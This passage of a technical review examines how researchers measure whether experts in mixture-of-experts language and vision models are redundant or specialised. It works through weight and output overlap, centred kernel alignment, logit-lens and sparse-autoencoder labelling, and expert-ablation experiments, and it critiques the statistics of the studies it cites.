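| Qwen | 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 55.3% | 57.2% |

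Not every score improved. In the largest model, the score on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, fell from 49.3% to 47.3%. In the smaller Qwen model, changing the number of common directions from 8 to 2, 4, 16 or 32 made little difference, and the average score stayed between 53.4% and 54.0%.

SD-MoE processed about 5% fewer tokens per second during training but remained stable at a learning rate of 0.0004, while the ordinary Qwen model diverged above 0.0001. Huang and colleagues report a 30% improvement in training efficiency. Treating large shared gradients separately may have made optimisation easier, which would improve the scores even if the experts became no more specialised.

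The SD-MoE paper also reports that the similarity between its experts fell below 0.1. This figure probably describes only the expert-specific parts, because the model adds the shared component $W_c$ back before an expert processes a token, and the complete experts therefore still share the common directions. SD-MoE lets experts learn shared processing once, rather than removing it.

### Perpendicular weights, similar outputs

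*Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) measured the overlap in experts' weights and in their outputs in the same small language model, which has about 130 million parameters and six layers, each with eight experts and top-2 routing. To measure weight overlap, Kim flattened one input matrix from each expert and averaged the squared cosine over all pairs of experts. Output overlap was the average squared cosine between the outputs of the two experts that the router chose for each token. The weight overlap was 0.00054 and the output overlap was 0.57.

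Two small matrices show how this can happen. Let $W_1$ be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let $W_2$ reverse the sign of the second entry:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) flatten to (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), which are perpendicular. Yet both matrices map the input (1, 0) to (1, 0), while they map (0, 1) to opposite outputs. A flattened cosine of zero means that agreement and disagreement balance over all input directions, but real inputs are more common in some directions than others.

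*InstructMoLE* (2025), a study of image generation with small experts, gives the general relation. For linear experts, the cosine between their outputs over a whole set of tokens is

$$\cos=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W_1CW_2^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(W_1CW_1^{\top})\;\mathrm{tr}(W_2CW_2^{\top})}}$$

where $C$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the inputs. If the inputs extend equally in every direction, this is the cosine of the flattened weights. If the inputs are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and the cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. *Function Over Form* makes a related objection to methods that push experts' weights apart: the weights may end up differing only in directions that the inputs never take.

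Kim's figures for weight and output overlap are closer together when each is compared with chance. Each flattened weight matrix has about a million entries, so unrelated matrices would have a squared cosine of about 0.000001, and the measured weight overlap is about 570 times that. The outputs have 512 entries, so their chance level is about 0.002, and the measured overlap is about 290 times that. The weights are therefore much more alike than random matrices, even though they are nearly perpendicular.

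Kim also trained the model with a penalty on weight overlap at seven strengths, including zero. Across these strengths, the correlation between weight overlap and output overlap was −0.29, with a p-value of 0.52. Kim concludes that the two are largely independent, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to 0.59, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one.

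The penalty also increased the weight overlap it was meant to reduce, from 0.00054 without it to 0.0028 at the highest strength, while output overlap stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 in the settings listed. (The paper puts the largest increase in weight overlap at 114%, but its values give 412%.) The experiment therefore shows that this penalty is an unreliable way to separate experts, but not whether more perpendicular weights would make the outputs differ more.

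A penalty on the outputs themselves worked better in *InstructMoLE*. On 1,190 image-editing instructions, it lowered the highest similarity between any two experts' outputs from 0.96 to 0.48, and routing became slightly more even.

High output overlap isn't universal. *FastMMoE* (2025) measured output cosines close to zero in most layers of InternVL3.5, a model that processes images and text. Reducing the 2,048-dimensional outputs to their 32 main components raised the cosines to between 0.05 and 0.14. *FastMMoE* suggests that the experts share some meaning in this smaller space. The cosine between two random vectors in 32 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so these values are notable only as averages over many tokens or pairs.

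The two studies also treat signs differently. Kim's measure averages squared cosines, so it counts consistently opposite outputs as overlap. If two experts' outputs have a cosine of 0.76 on half of the tokens and −0.76 on the other half, the ordinary average is 0, but the average square is about 0.58. Kim also used no load-balancing loss, so a few heavily used pairs of experts may account for much of the result.

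### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two experts arrange a set of tokens instead of comparing their outputs directly. Researchers run both experts on the same $T$ tokens, put the outputs in the rows of two tables $Y_i$ and $Y_j$, and subtract the mean of each column. *ITC-MoE* (2026), which compresses mixture-of-experts models, uses the standard linear version:

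$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)=\frac{\|Y_i^{\top}Y_j\|_F^2}{\|Y_i^{\top}Y_i\|_F\;\|Y_j^{\top}Y_j\|_F}$$

$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Equivalently, one can list the dot products between one expert's centred outputs for every pair of tokens, make the same list for the other expert, and take the cosine of the two lists. CKA is 1 if both experts' outputs have the same pattern of similarity between tokens, even if one expert's outputs are a rotated or enlarged version of the other's.

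The next table applies several measures to the two examples, using the four tokens (±3, ±1). The last row uses the formula Hua and colleagues print in *Meta Expert*, the cosine between the experts' output covariances.

| Measure | Same input direction, perpendicular outputs ($u_1v^{\top}$ and $u_2v^{\top}$) | Identity and sign reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of flattened weights | 0 | 0 |
| Best-matched input direction | 1 | 1 |
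| Average cosine of outputs | 0 | 0.8 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of output covariances | 0 | 1 |

CKA is 1 for both pairs, but replacing either expert with its partner would change the layer's output. The replacement would write in the wrong direction in the first pair and reverse one entry in the second. A high CKA means that two experts extract the same information from the tokens, which is a weaker property than redundancy.

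The table also shows that the last formula is not CKA, although Hua and colleagues describe it as exactly equivalent. For the first pair, the two measures give opposite extreme values. If the code follows the printed formula, the redundancy scores in *Meta Expert* aren't based on CKA.

CKA also has a chance level above zero. For two unrelated experts whose outputs each have a participation ratio of 256, the chance level is about 0.20 with 1,000 tokens and 0.003 with 100,000. With a fixed number of tokens, it approaches 1 as the outputs vary along more directions.

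Do, Le and Tran (2024), in *SimSMoE*, dealt with this problem when they used CKA as a training penalty. They first passed the experts' outputs through a small extra network that reduced them to roughly as many dimensions as there were experts. They then penalised pairs of experts whose CKA exceeded a threshold, and thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well.

Experts that shared more tokens had more similar outputs, and similarity was lower in deeper layers. The penalty improved text prediction slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 bits per character, in models with up to 134 million parameters. But training also adjusts the extra network, and this could lower the measured similarity without making the experts themselves more different. The threshold is tuned, so it doesn't mark the point where experts become redundant.

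### Redundancy scores for many experts

Hua and colleagues summarise all the pairs in one number. They arrange the similarities among $E$ experts in a table, with 1 for each expert's similarity to itself, and calculate the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_E$. Their redundancy score is the Gini coefficient of these eigenvalues:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|}{2E\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

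If all similarities between different experts are zero, every eigenvalue is 1 and $\rho$ is 0. If eight experts form four pairs of copies, with no similarity between pairs, four eigenvalues are 2, four are 0, and $\rho$ is 0.5. If all experts have the same similarity $c$ to one another, $\rho$ is $c(1-1/E)$. Unrelated experts with a chance similarity of 0.25 would therefore score about 0.25 rather than 0.

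The study compares ordinary experts, which belong to one layer, with "meta experts", which every layer can use. Replacing more of the ordinary experts with meta experts lowered both redundancy and prediction error. When trained with the same amount of computation, the best designs matched the ordinary model's prediction error with 70% to 80% as many experts.

Lower redundancy didn't always come with better predictions. When each token used more ordinary experts and fewer meta experts, redundancy fell but predictions got worse. Dividing the meta experts into two pools increased redundancy but slightly improved predictions, a result Hua and colleagues don't explain. Their redundancy score may describe how experts are organised, but it can't replace measuring model quality directly.

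*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) estimates how many independent directions the experts' outputs span. In every layer, its three estimates were at most 63% to 65% of the number of experts, which would be about 41 directions for 64 experts. But unrelated experts could also produce estimates this low if their outputs had limited variety. For example, 64 random outputs that vary evenly along 110 directions have a participation ratio of only about 40, or 63% of the number of experts.

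Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, use a simpler score, pairwise expert similarity. They run all the experts on each token, take the ordinary cosine between each pair of outputs, and average over pairs and tokens. Their models have 32 experts per layer and normally use four per token. They use 4 million random tokens to compare the auxiliary load-balancing loss with a loss that makes the router's vectors perpendicular.

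| Total parameters | Similarity, auxiliary loss | Similarity, perpendicular router | Perplexity, auxiliary loss | Perplexity, perpendicular router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 627 million | 0.0255 | 0.0044 | 14.09 | 13.69 |
| 3.14 billion | 0.0241 | 0.0028 | 8.52 | 8.30 |

The perpendicular router reduced similarity by more than 80%, but similarity was already low. If we interpret the values as the common part's share of the squared length, as with Mixtral's Jacobian alignments, that share fell from about 2.5% to less than 0.5%. This change may be too small to explain the better perplexity, which could also come from the new loss changing which tokens each expert learns from.

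For each model, Omi and colleagues report the similarity from the layer where it is lowest, because individual layers sometimes had very high values, especially with the auxiliary loss. But the layers with high values may be the ones where the experts are redundant. Positive and negative cosines can also cancel in the average.

### Tokens that an expert never receives

Running every expert on every token makes their outputs comparable, but the model never computes most of these outputs in normal use. In Omi and colleagues' models, the router chooses four of 32 experts for each token, so only six of the 496 possible pairs consist of two chosen experts. Almost 99% of the comparisons therefore involve at least one expert that the router didn't choose.

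Suppose two experts give identical outputs on one token that both receive, and perpendicular outputs on nine tokens that neither receives. The average cosine similarity between their outputs is 0.1, so they look distinct, although they are interchangeable wherever the model uses them. If their outputs are instead identical on the nine unused tokens and perpendicular on the one they receive, the average is 0.9 and they look redundant.

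Experts may also differ on unfamiliar tokens without having learned to. Training adjusts an expert only on the tokens that the router sends it, so its response to very different tokens may depend largely on its random starting weights. Experts that started as identical copies may instead still agree on unfamiliar tokens, because training gave them little reason to change there.

Ordinary cosine similarity ignores the size of the outputs, so it counts a tiny output as much as a large one, even if the tiny one would barely affect the layer. CKA is more sensitive to large outputs, so a few unfamiliar tokens that produce extreme outputs can dominate the score.

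Kim avoids these problems by comparing only experts that the router chose together. But this can miss the clearest case of redundancy, two identical experts that never process the same token. To find out whether expert B could replace expert A, researchers have to run B on A's tokens, even if the router never sent them to B. Averaging over all tokens mixes this comparison with many irrelevant ones.

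## What the experts have learned: decoding content rather than measuring distance

Principal angles, Jacobian alignment and centred kernel alignment can show that two experts differ, but not what either does. None of these measures would change if a researcher rotated every hidden state in a layer and adjusted the experts' weights so that they did the same work as before. A pair of experts for Java and geometry could therefore get the same value as a pair for surnames and brackets. To name what an expert has learned, researchers have to connect its inputs or outputs to something people can recognise, such as words, passages of text or pictures.

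### The words an expert receives and the words it promotes

*The Expert Strikes Back* makes this connection through the vocabulary. A language model ends with a matrix that converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Applying that matrix directly to one expert's output, a technique called the logit lens, shows which tokens the expert promotes.

The researchers sorted the vocabulary into groups of tokens with similar vectors in this matrix, using 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and then 5,000 groups. One of the 5,000 groups contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey". They then ran a million tokens through OLMoE and calculated the share of an expert's tokens in each group, $P(c)$, and the average of these shares over all the experts in the layer, $Q(c)$. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

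$$S=\frac12\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no group in common. For example, with two groups, if the layer's average is (0.5, 0.5) and the expert is at (0.9, 0.1), the score is 0.15. The routing score applies the formula to the tokens an expert receives, and the functional score applies it to the tokens the expert promotes.

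Small samples would raise both scores, so the researchers subtract the score of a hypothetical expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average distribution. An average OLMoE expert receives 125,000 of the million tokens, so the correction is below 0.01 even with 5,000 groups.

The two scores can disagree in either direction, as three OLMoE experts illustrate.

| Expert's role | Layer | Routing score, 10 groups | Routing score, 5,000 groups | Functional score, 10 groups | Functional score, 5,000 groups |
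|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 15 | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Rules of role-playing games | 14 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 9 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive fairly ordinary tokens but promote unusual ones. The third receives distinctive fragments such as "iy" and "awa" and promotes a wide variety of other tokens. Averaged over each layer, the routing score rises early in the network and again, more strongly, in the middle layers, while the functional score rises steeply only in the late layers. The difference in the early layers may come from the method, because their outputs are still far from the vocabulary space and the logit lens decodes them poorly.

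An expert with a low routing score may still specialise by subject, because the score depends on which tokens arrive, not on the text around them. The role-playing expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", but in its strongest examples these words come from passages about dungeons, spells and character classes. Its inputs might score as much more distinctive on a measure based on hidden states, which also reflect context.

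The researchers conclude that deep experts perform narrow tasks, because late-layer functional scores are much higher with 5,000 groups than with ten. Part of this increase is automatic, because merging two groups can never raise the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A finer division will therefore nearly always give a higher score, even for a broad specialist. The ten groups also don't correspond to subjects, and one of them contains word stems such as "analys", "synth" and "correl". A biology expert could score low with ten groups because biological words are scattered across them.

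An expert can also have a high functional score without performing a useful task. If each of 64 experts added its own fixed random vector to every token, each would promote its own arbitrary words, whatever the token. If those words fell into different groups, every expert would score about 0.94. Researchers need other evidence to show that the promoted words suit the text.

### Testing the labels

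To label the experts, the researchers cut two million tokens of varied text into 32-token passages and found the passages where each expert's weighted output was largest. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of each expert's top 40 passages, along with the promoted tokens, and wrote a one-sentence description. They labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

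The descriptions vary widely. An expert in OLMoE's layer 1 completes chemical and biological words with endings such as "-amine" and "-ase", and one in ERNIE's layer 15 continues phrases after "and" or "or". Others deal with patents and legal citations (OLMoE's layer 4) or Iranian provinces, counties and districts (Qwen3's layer 44). According to the researchers, many experts work within one domain, but a specific operation describes them better than the domain does.

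They checked each description by asking a language model which of 20 passages fit it, ten more of the expert's top passages and ten from other experts. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, but Lasy and colleagues point out that a judge that accepted all 20 passages would score 0.67. The test also uses only extreme cases. The top 40 passages are fewer than one in 1,500 of the 62,500 that make up the two million tokens, whereas an average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight.

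Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method but tested the descriptions on more typical inputs. For each expert, they used 15 passages containing at least one token that the router sent to it and 85 containing none. The average F1 was 0.31 in OLMoE and 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b, where always answering "yes" would give 0.26. In OLMoE, a plain list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored slightly higher, at 0.34, and 19% of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. The judge was stricter than in the original test, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But under the same strict judge, their descriptions built from 45 features per expert reached 0.60 and 0.49 respectively. Labels based on top passages may therefore describe an expert's strongest effects well but most of its behaviour poorly.

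The failures analysed in *The Expert Strikes Back* support this reading. One description of an expert in OLMoE's last layer mentioned verbs of achievement, because words like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in the examples. But most of the expert's passages contained ordinary verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise", and the judge accepted only one in ten of the passages.

The researchers also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the next word. They picked 30 OLMoE experts and had Gemini write 20 sentences for each from its label alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote the target word, "room". They ranked the layer's 64 experts by how much each added to the target word's score, and the labelled expert was usually among the top eight.

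But only eight of the 64 experts run on any token, and the other 56 add exactly zero to the target's score. Any expert that runs and raises the score even slightly is in the top eight, so only first place would be strong evidence. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert didn't run in 80% of cases, but a randomly chosen expert wouldn't run in 87.5%. The experts ran consistently on sentences written for them, so the labels do predict when an expert will run, but they are weaker evidence about what it contributes once it runs.

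The researchers also argue that whole experts are easier to label because their individual neurons match concepts more closely. They tested how well a few neurons could detect each of 58 concepts, such as "this token is a verb" or "this token is in a numerator", in 12 models. One neuron in the best expert was often enough, while ordinary feed-forward networks usually needed more.

But the comparison may favour experts. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. Unless they rebalanced the examples afterwards, if 90% of an expert's tokens were verbs, a detector could score 0.95 by always answering "verb", without using any neuron. They also picked the best result from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but from 32 layers in the ordinary OLMo-7B, so a high score was more likely to occur by chance among the experts.

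The low scores on ordinary traffic suggest that *The Expert Strikes Back* does not settle whether experts specialise in topics or in grammar, although its lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning says that it "settles a long-running debate" on the question.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active on any one token. Because of this limit, many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as import statements in Java.

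*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, on the same conference's programme, uses sparse autoencoders to define a Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how strongly experts specialise by meaning. The index rises and falls during training, and it doesn't increase indefinitely as models get better. The researchers suggest that some intermediate degree of specialisation is best. The index's trajectory can't establish this by itself, because many other properties change during training, but it is a reason not to assume that more specialisation is better.

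*SAE Interprets MoE* gives a detailed example of how researchers can attribute features to experts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a whole mixture-of-experts layer. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs $u_j$, and the strength of an active feature $i$ is a dot product with the sum, plus a constant. It therefore splits exactly into one contribution per expert:

$$f_i=\sum_j g_j\,(a_i\cdot u_j)+b_i$$

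Here $a_i$ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. If three experts contribute 3, 1 and −0.5, the method drops the negative value and gives them shares of 75%, 25% and 0%. An expert "dominates" a feature if its share, averaged over a large body of text, is at least 20%.

The researchers applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features in each. In every layer, 57% to 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert. They compared the 20% threshold with an even share among all 128 experts, which is 0.8%. That baseline is too low for narrow features, because a feature that always appears in nearly the same context will usually activate the same eight experts, and an even share among those is 12.5%.

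Pairs of experts in layer 30 dominate very few of the same features, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.0016. Most of this low overlap follows from the threshold, which rarely gives a feature more than two dominant experts. Picking the same number of dominant experts per feature at random from 128 equally active ones would give an average of about 0.002.

The experts that share the most features tend to specialise in the same domain. The researchers had GPT-5.5 describe the features, name each expert from these descriptions and sort the names into 11 domains. In 19 of the 20 pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.05, both experts belonged to the same domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. This is slightly circular, because shared features also make experts' names more alike. But the median share of common features in these pairs was only about 12%, so most of each name must be based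 on features the two experts don't share.

The names can be quite specific. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. For another, 78.1% concerned geometry, compared with 2.0% from other experts. Some experts combine unrelated subjects. For example, one has features that cover both algorithms and physical exercise.

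Lasy and colleagues consider such mixtures normal because the features that best predicted each expert's selection were spread over many semantic groups. They suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little interference because those subjects rarely occur together.

The two studies may disagree because they decode different things. Lasy and colleagues used hidden-state features that predict whether the router picks an expert, while the Qwen3 study used output features produced mostly by the expert. An expert could receive a mixed set of tokens and still be the main source of a more coherent set of features. Qwen3 also has more experts per layer than OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts may handle a narrower range of content. Applying both methods to the same layer would distinguish between these explanations.

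### Different favourite pictures, similar distinctions

*Beyond Routing* applies methods from visual neuroscience to models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which process each picture. All the experts in a model build on three shared blocks of layers. The models were trained on 100,000 unlabelled pictures to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. The routing evidently follows content, since the four-expert models sent both versions to the same pair of experts 79% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

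To find out which pictures each expert responds to most strongly, the researchers bypassed the router, ran every picture through every expert and picked the pictures that produced the longest output vectors for each one. On a test set with ten classes, one expert seemed to respond most strongly to deer. But on THINGS, a collection of 26,107 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy, finely textured pictures, whatever they showed.

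THINGS also includes ratings of objects on 66 dimensions, derived from about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers used these dimensions to predict both the router's score for each expert and the strength of the expert's response. For a model with four experts, the table shows the dimension with the largest coefficient in each case.

| Expert | Router's score | Variance explained | Expert's response | Variance explained |
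|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | house or furnishing | 0.475 | electronics | 0.144 |
| 1 | animal | 0.531 | fine-grained pattern | 0.125 |
| 2 | house or furnishing | 0.538 | transport or movement | 0.200 |
| 3 | animal | 0.416 | animal | 0.144 |

The router and the expert have the same leading dimension only for expert 3. Based on routing alone, experts 0 and 2 would look like duplicates, and so would experts 1 and 3. The names for the experts' responses are tentative because the human dimensions explain at most 20% of the variance in response strength.

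Despite their different preferences, the experts distinguish categories in much the same way. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each expert's outputs to tell apart every pair of categories, and measured their accuracy. All four experts separated animals from objects well, but were worse at separating categories within either group. The researchers describe the experts' representational geometries as "strikingly similar".

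Representational similarity analysis tests this kind of similarity directly. It measures the distance between an expert's outputs for every pair of pictures, does the same for another expert, and correlates the two sets of distances. Like centred kernel alignment, it compares how experts arrange their inputs, so rotating one expert's outputs does not change the result.

A small example shows how the arrangement can match while the preferences differ. Suppose that two experts each give one number per picture:

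| Picture | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 3 | 1 |
| Truck | 2 | 2 |
| Plane | 1 | 3 |

For experts A and B, neighbouring pictures are 1 apart and the deer and the plane are 2 apart, so representational similarity analysis gives a perfect match. Yet A responds most strongly to the deer and B to the plane. Response strength is an output's distance from zero, and the distances between pictures don't depend on where zero lies. If two experts' distances match exactly, one set of outputs is a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other, and only the shift can change which picture gets the strongest response.

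The similar category maps are weaker evidence than matching distances would be. Stretching an expert's outputs along one axis changes the distances between them, but two categories that a straight line could separate remain separable. The researchers ran a representational similarity analysis for a different purpose. They compared experts across ten separately trained models of each size, using one picture for each of the 1,854 objects, and found two groups: one preferred animate, organic, irregular pictures and the other artificial, geometric ones. The distances are therefore not the same for all experts. But the researchers considered only 2 to 15 groups, so they could not have found that all the experts belong to a single group.

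The experts could also have similar category maps without having learned them, because they all receive the same features from the shared blocks. If those features already distinguish animals from objects, an untrained expert might preserve the distinction. Measuring an untrained expert would give a baseline for how similar the maps are without learning in the experts. Even without that baseline, the result is a good reason not to merge experts just because their category maps match, since one may respond mainly to texture and another to vehicles.

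### Whether geometry and content go together

Experts can differ in nameable content without differing much in geometry, and the reverse is also possible. The image experts have different preferences but separate categories similarly. The experts that Liu trained on random pairs of vectors had unrelated Jacobians, although their task had no nameable content.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, how much experts appear to overlap depends on whether researchers examine their inputs or their outputs. Tian and colleagues' distances imply that two experts share 26% to 33% of their 128-dimensional input subspaces, while the features that experts dominate in the output hardly overlap. Neither result could have been predicted from the other, but they are compatible, because experts can read from common directions and write different things, and because the 20% threshold removes small contributions.

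The overlap in experts' decoded features partly tracks their subject domains. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, a random pair of experts from the same domain shares more features than a random pair from different domains 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The natural next step would be to test whether principal angles or Jacobian alignment, each calculated for the same pairs, predicts which experts have similar content.

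The categories that researchers choose also affect what they find. One image expert is a deer specialist when tested on ten classes of picture, but a texture specialist when tested on a broader collection. In layer 30 of Qwen3, 36 of the 128 experts deal mainly with punctuation and layout, language, or names and identifiers, so a list of school subjects would have scattered or missed them. Sparse autoencoders avoid a fixed list at the start, but categories still have to be chosen later. GPT-5.5 wrote the feature descriptions, named the experts, drew the boundaries between domains and judged how many features fitted each theme.

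*Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) compares human categories with those a model learns on its own. The models were trained to compress and reconstruct 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. When the router was made to send each of these five categories to its own expert, the reconstruction error was 16.6. When it could divide the sketches without using the labels, the error was lowest with about seven experts, at 15.7. Part of the improvement may come from the two additional experts.

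The free division correlated with the labels at 0.80, so the router's groups largely matched the human categories. People draw some cats as whole animals and others as faces that look much like human ones. An expert for round faces would look poorly specialised when scored against the five labels, even if that grouping made the sketches easier to redraw.

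## What removing, replacing and retraining experts shows

A label such as "Java expert" describes what an expert does, but not whether the model needs it. The model's overall score doesn't show this either, because it depends only on the experts' combined output. Suppose two experts always run together with equal weights. If a researcher adds the output of any third network to one expert's output and subtracts it from the other's, the layer's output stays the same. Countless different pairs of experts therefore give the same score.

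Researchers get more direct evidence by blocking or replacing particular experts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

### Accurate predictions from poorly identified experts

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, prove how much a fitted model's overall accuracy can differ from the accuracy of its estimates of the individual experts. In their setting, a router assigns probabilities to the active experts for each input, and the response is the prediction of one of those experts plus random noise. They fit a model of the same form to $n$ observations. Its error in the overall distribution of responses shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, whether or not the experts differ much.

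The guarantee for the individual experts is weaker. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest average difference between two experts' predictions, and let $K$ be the number of experts active on each input. Leaving out constants, the error in an individual expert is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^{2K-2}}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

With eight experts, halving $\Delta$ multiplies this bound by 16,384 if all eight run on every input, but by four if two run. If only one runs, the bound doesn't change. When all the experts run but form well-separated clusters, the exponent depends on the size of the largest cluster instead of the total number of experts.

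Similar experts are hard to identify. Suppose two equally likely experts predict 0.1 above and 0.1 below the same value, and the noise has variance 1. The responses then have the same mean as with a single expert predicting that value, and a variance of 1.01 instead of 1. Halving the gap between the experts cuts the extra variance to a quarter, so the data contain even less evidence of two experts.

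The theorem therefore shows that separation makes experts easier to recover from data, but not that it improves predictions, since the overall error shrinks at the same rate without it. The results are upper bounds, so the true errors may be smaller. They assume that the number of experts and the noise level are known and that training finds the best possible fit. With sparse routing, they cover each expert only in the input regions where it runs, and rarely used regions add a further error. Language models differ from this setting because their layers sum the experts' outputs instead of drawing a response from one expert.

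### Blocking the top-ranked experts

Dai and colleagues ran an early intervention to test whether experts are redundant. For each token, they blocked a certain share of the experts, starting with those that had the highest router scores, and let the router choose the usual number from the rest. If the remaining experts can do the same work, the prediction loss should hardly rise, so a larger rise suggests less redundancy.

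Dai and colleagues compared a DeepSeekMoE model with 2 billion parameters, which runs seven of its 63 routed experts and one shared expert, with a GShard model that runs two of 16 larger experts. Both models started with a loss of 1.808 on the Pile. Blocking a sixteenth of the experts removes a roughly comparable share of each model's choices, one of two for GShard and about four of seven for DeepSeekMoE. Blocking experts damaged DeepSeekMoE more, and Dai and colleagues conclude that its experts are harder to replace.

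However, the damage has two possible causes. The model loses what the blocked experts had learned, and it also gains outputs from substitutes that are processing unfamiliar tokens. An expert's output may be almost arbitrary for a kind of token it has never received. One model could therefore be damaged more than another because its substitutes produce worse outputs, even if its experts overlap just as much in what they have learned. Comparing substitution with leaving out the blocked experts' outputs would help to distinguish these causes.

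The result also depends on which experts researchers remove. DeepSeekMoE's loss was still comparable to that of an ordinary GShard model when it ran only its four top-ranked routed experts instead of seven, so the lower-ranked experts evidently matter less to its performance.

Dai and colleagues also switched off the shared expert and ran one more routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 45%. They call the shared expert irreplaceable, but the rest of the model had learned to rely on it. The increase therefore measures how much the finished model depends on the shared expert, not how well a model could do if it had trained with a different arrangement. They also trained models from scratch with one, two or four shared experts, which let the other components adapt to each arrangement, and the losses were almost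 identical at 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811.

### The selected expert and its companions

Tian and colleagues tested a geometric version of the idea that each expert processing a token contributes something the others lack. They had already found with their separation index that experts' input subspaces overlap, but this did not show whether the experts chosen for the same token complement one another.

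For a set of experts $P$, let $\rho(P)$ be the share of a token's squared length that lies outside their combined subspaces. The novelty of another expert $c$ is the share of this remainder that its subspace covers:

$$q(c\mid P)=\frac{\rho(P)-\rho(P\cup\{c\})}{\rho(P)}$$

The experiment varies the candidate expert and its companions separately. The candidate is either an expert that the router selected or the highest-scoring expert that it left out. The companions are either the experts that the router ranked above the selected one or, with few exceptions, an equally large set of other experts with similar loads.

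Suppose that the actual companions cover half of a token's squared length and the alternative companions cover none of it. The four combinations might then look like this:

| Candidate | Novelty beside actual companions | Novelty beside alternative companions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected expert | 20% | 60% |
| Rival | 10% | 25% |
| Selected expert's advantage | 10 points | 35 points |

The selected expert is better in both columns, but its advantage is 25 points smaller beside its actual companions. If the router combined experts that complement one another geometrically, the advantage should be larger there.

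Tian and colleagues ran this comparison on 39 cases, each for one position in the router's ranking in one layer. The selected expert had the higher novelty in all 39, although two of the estimates for OLMoE were too small to distinguish from zero. The actual companions reduced its advantage by a statistically clear amount in every case.

| Model | Cases | Average advantage, alternative companions | Average advantage, actual companions |
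|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 | 7.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Mixtral | 3 | 5.5 points | 1.0 point |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 15 | 8.4 points | 2.6 points |

This can happen even when the router chooses well, because it selects all the experts from the same hidden state, and experts that fit the token well tend to cover the same directions. Tian and colleagues call this saturation. Another check suggests that most of the reduction comes from how much the companions have already covered. When the comparison used only alternative companions that left nearly the same remainder as the actual ones, the average reduction fell from 5.8 to 1.8 points in DeepSeek-MoE, and from 9.7 to 1.2 points for OLMoE's second-ranked expert in layer 4. However, such close matches existed for fewer than 8% of the tokens, and those tokens may not be typical.

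When Tian and colleagues held the actual companions fixed and replaced only the candidate, the selected expert beat the control in all 39 cases. In a simpler experiment that replaced the candidate and its companions together, the top-ranked expert looked better than the controls in all nine layers, but every lower-ranked expert looked worse. That comparison was misleading because the controls' companions had left more of the token uncovered, which made the controls' task easier.

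### What lower-ranked experts add to prediction

Novelty describes only how well an expert's subspace fits the input. To measure how experts affect prediction, Tian and colleagues kept the router's choices fixed in one layer and added the selected experts one at a time, in order of their scores. Of the 39 additions, 24 improved prediction, and these were spread unevenly across the three models.

| Model | Additions that helped | Inconclusive additions | Largest reduction in loss |
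|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 17 | 4 | 0.091 |
| Mixtral | 3 | 0 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 4 | 11 | 0.019 |

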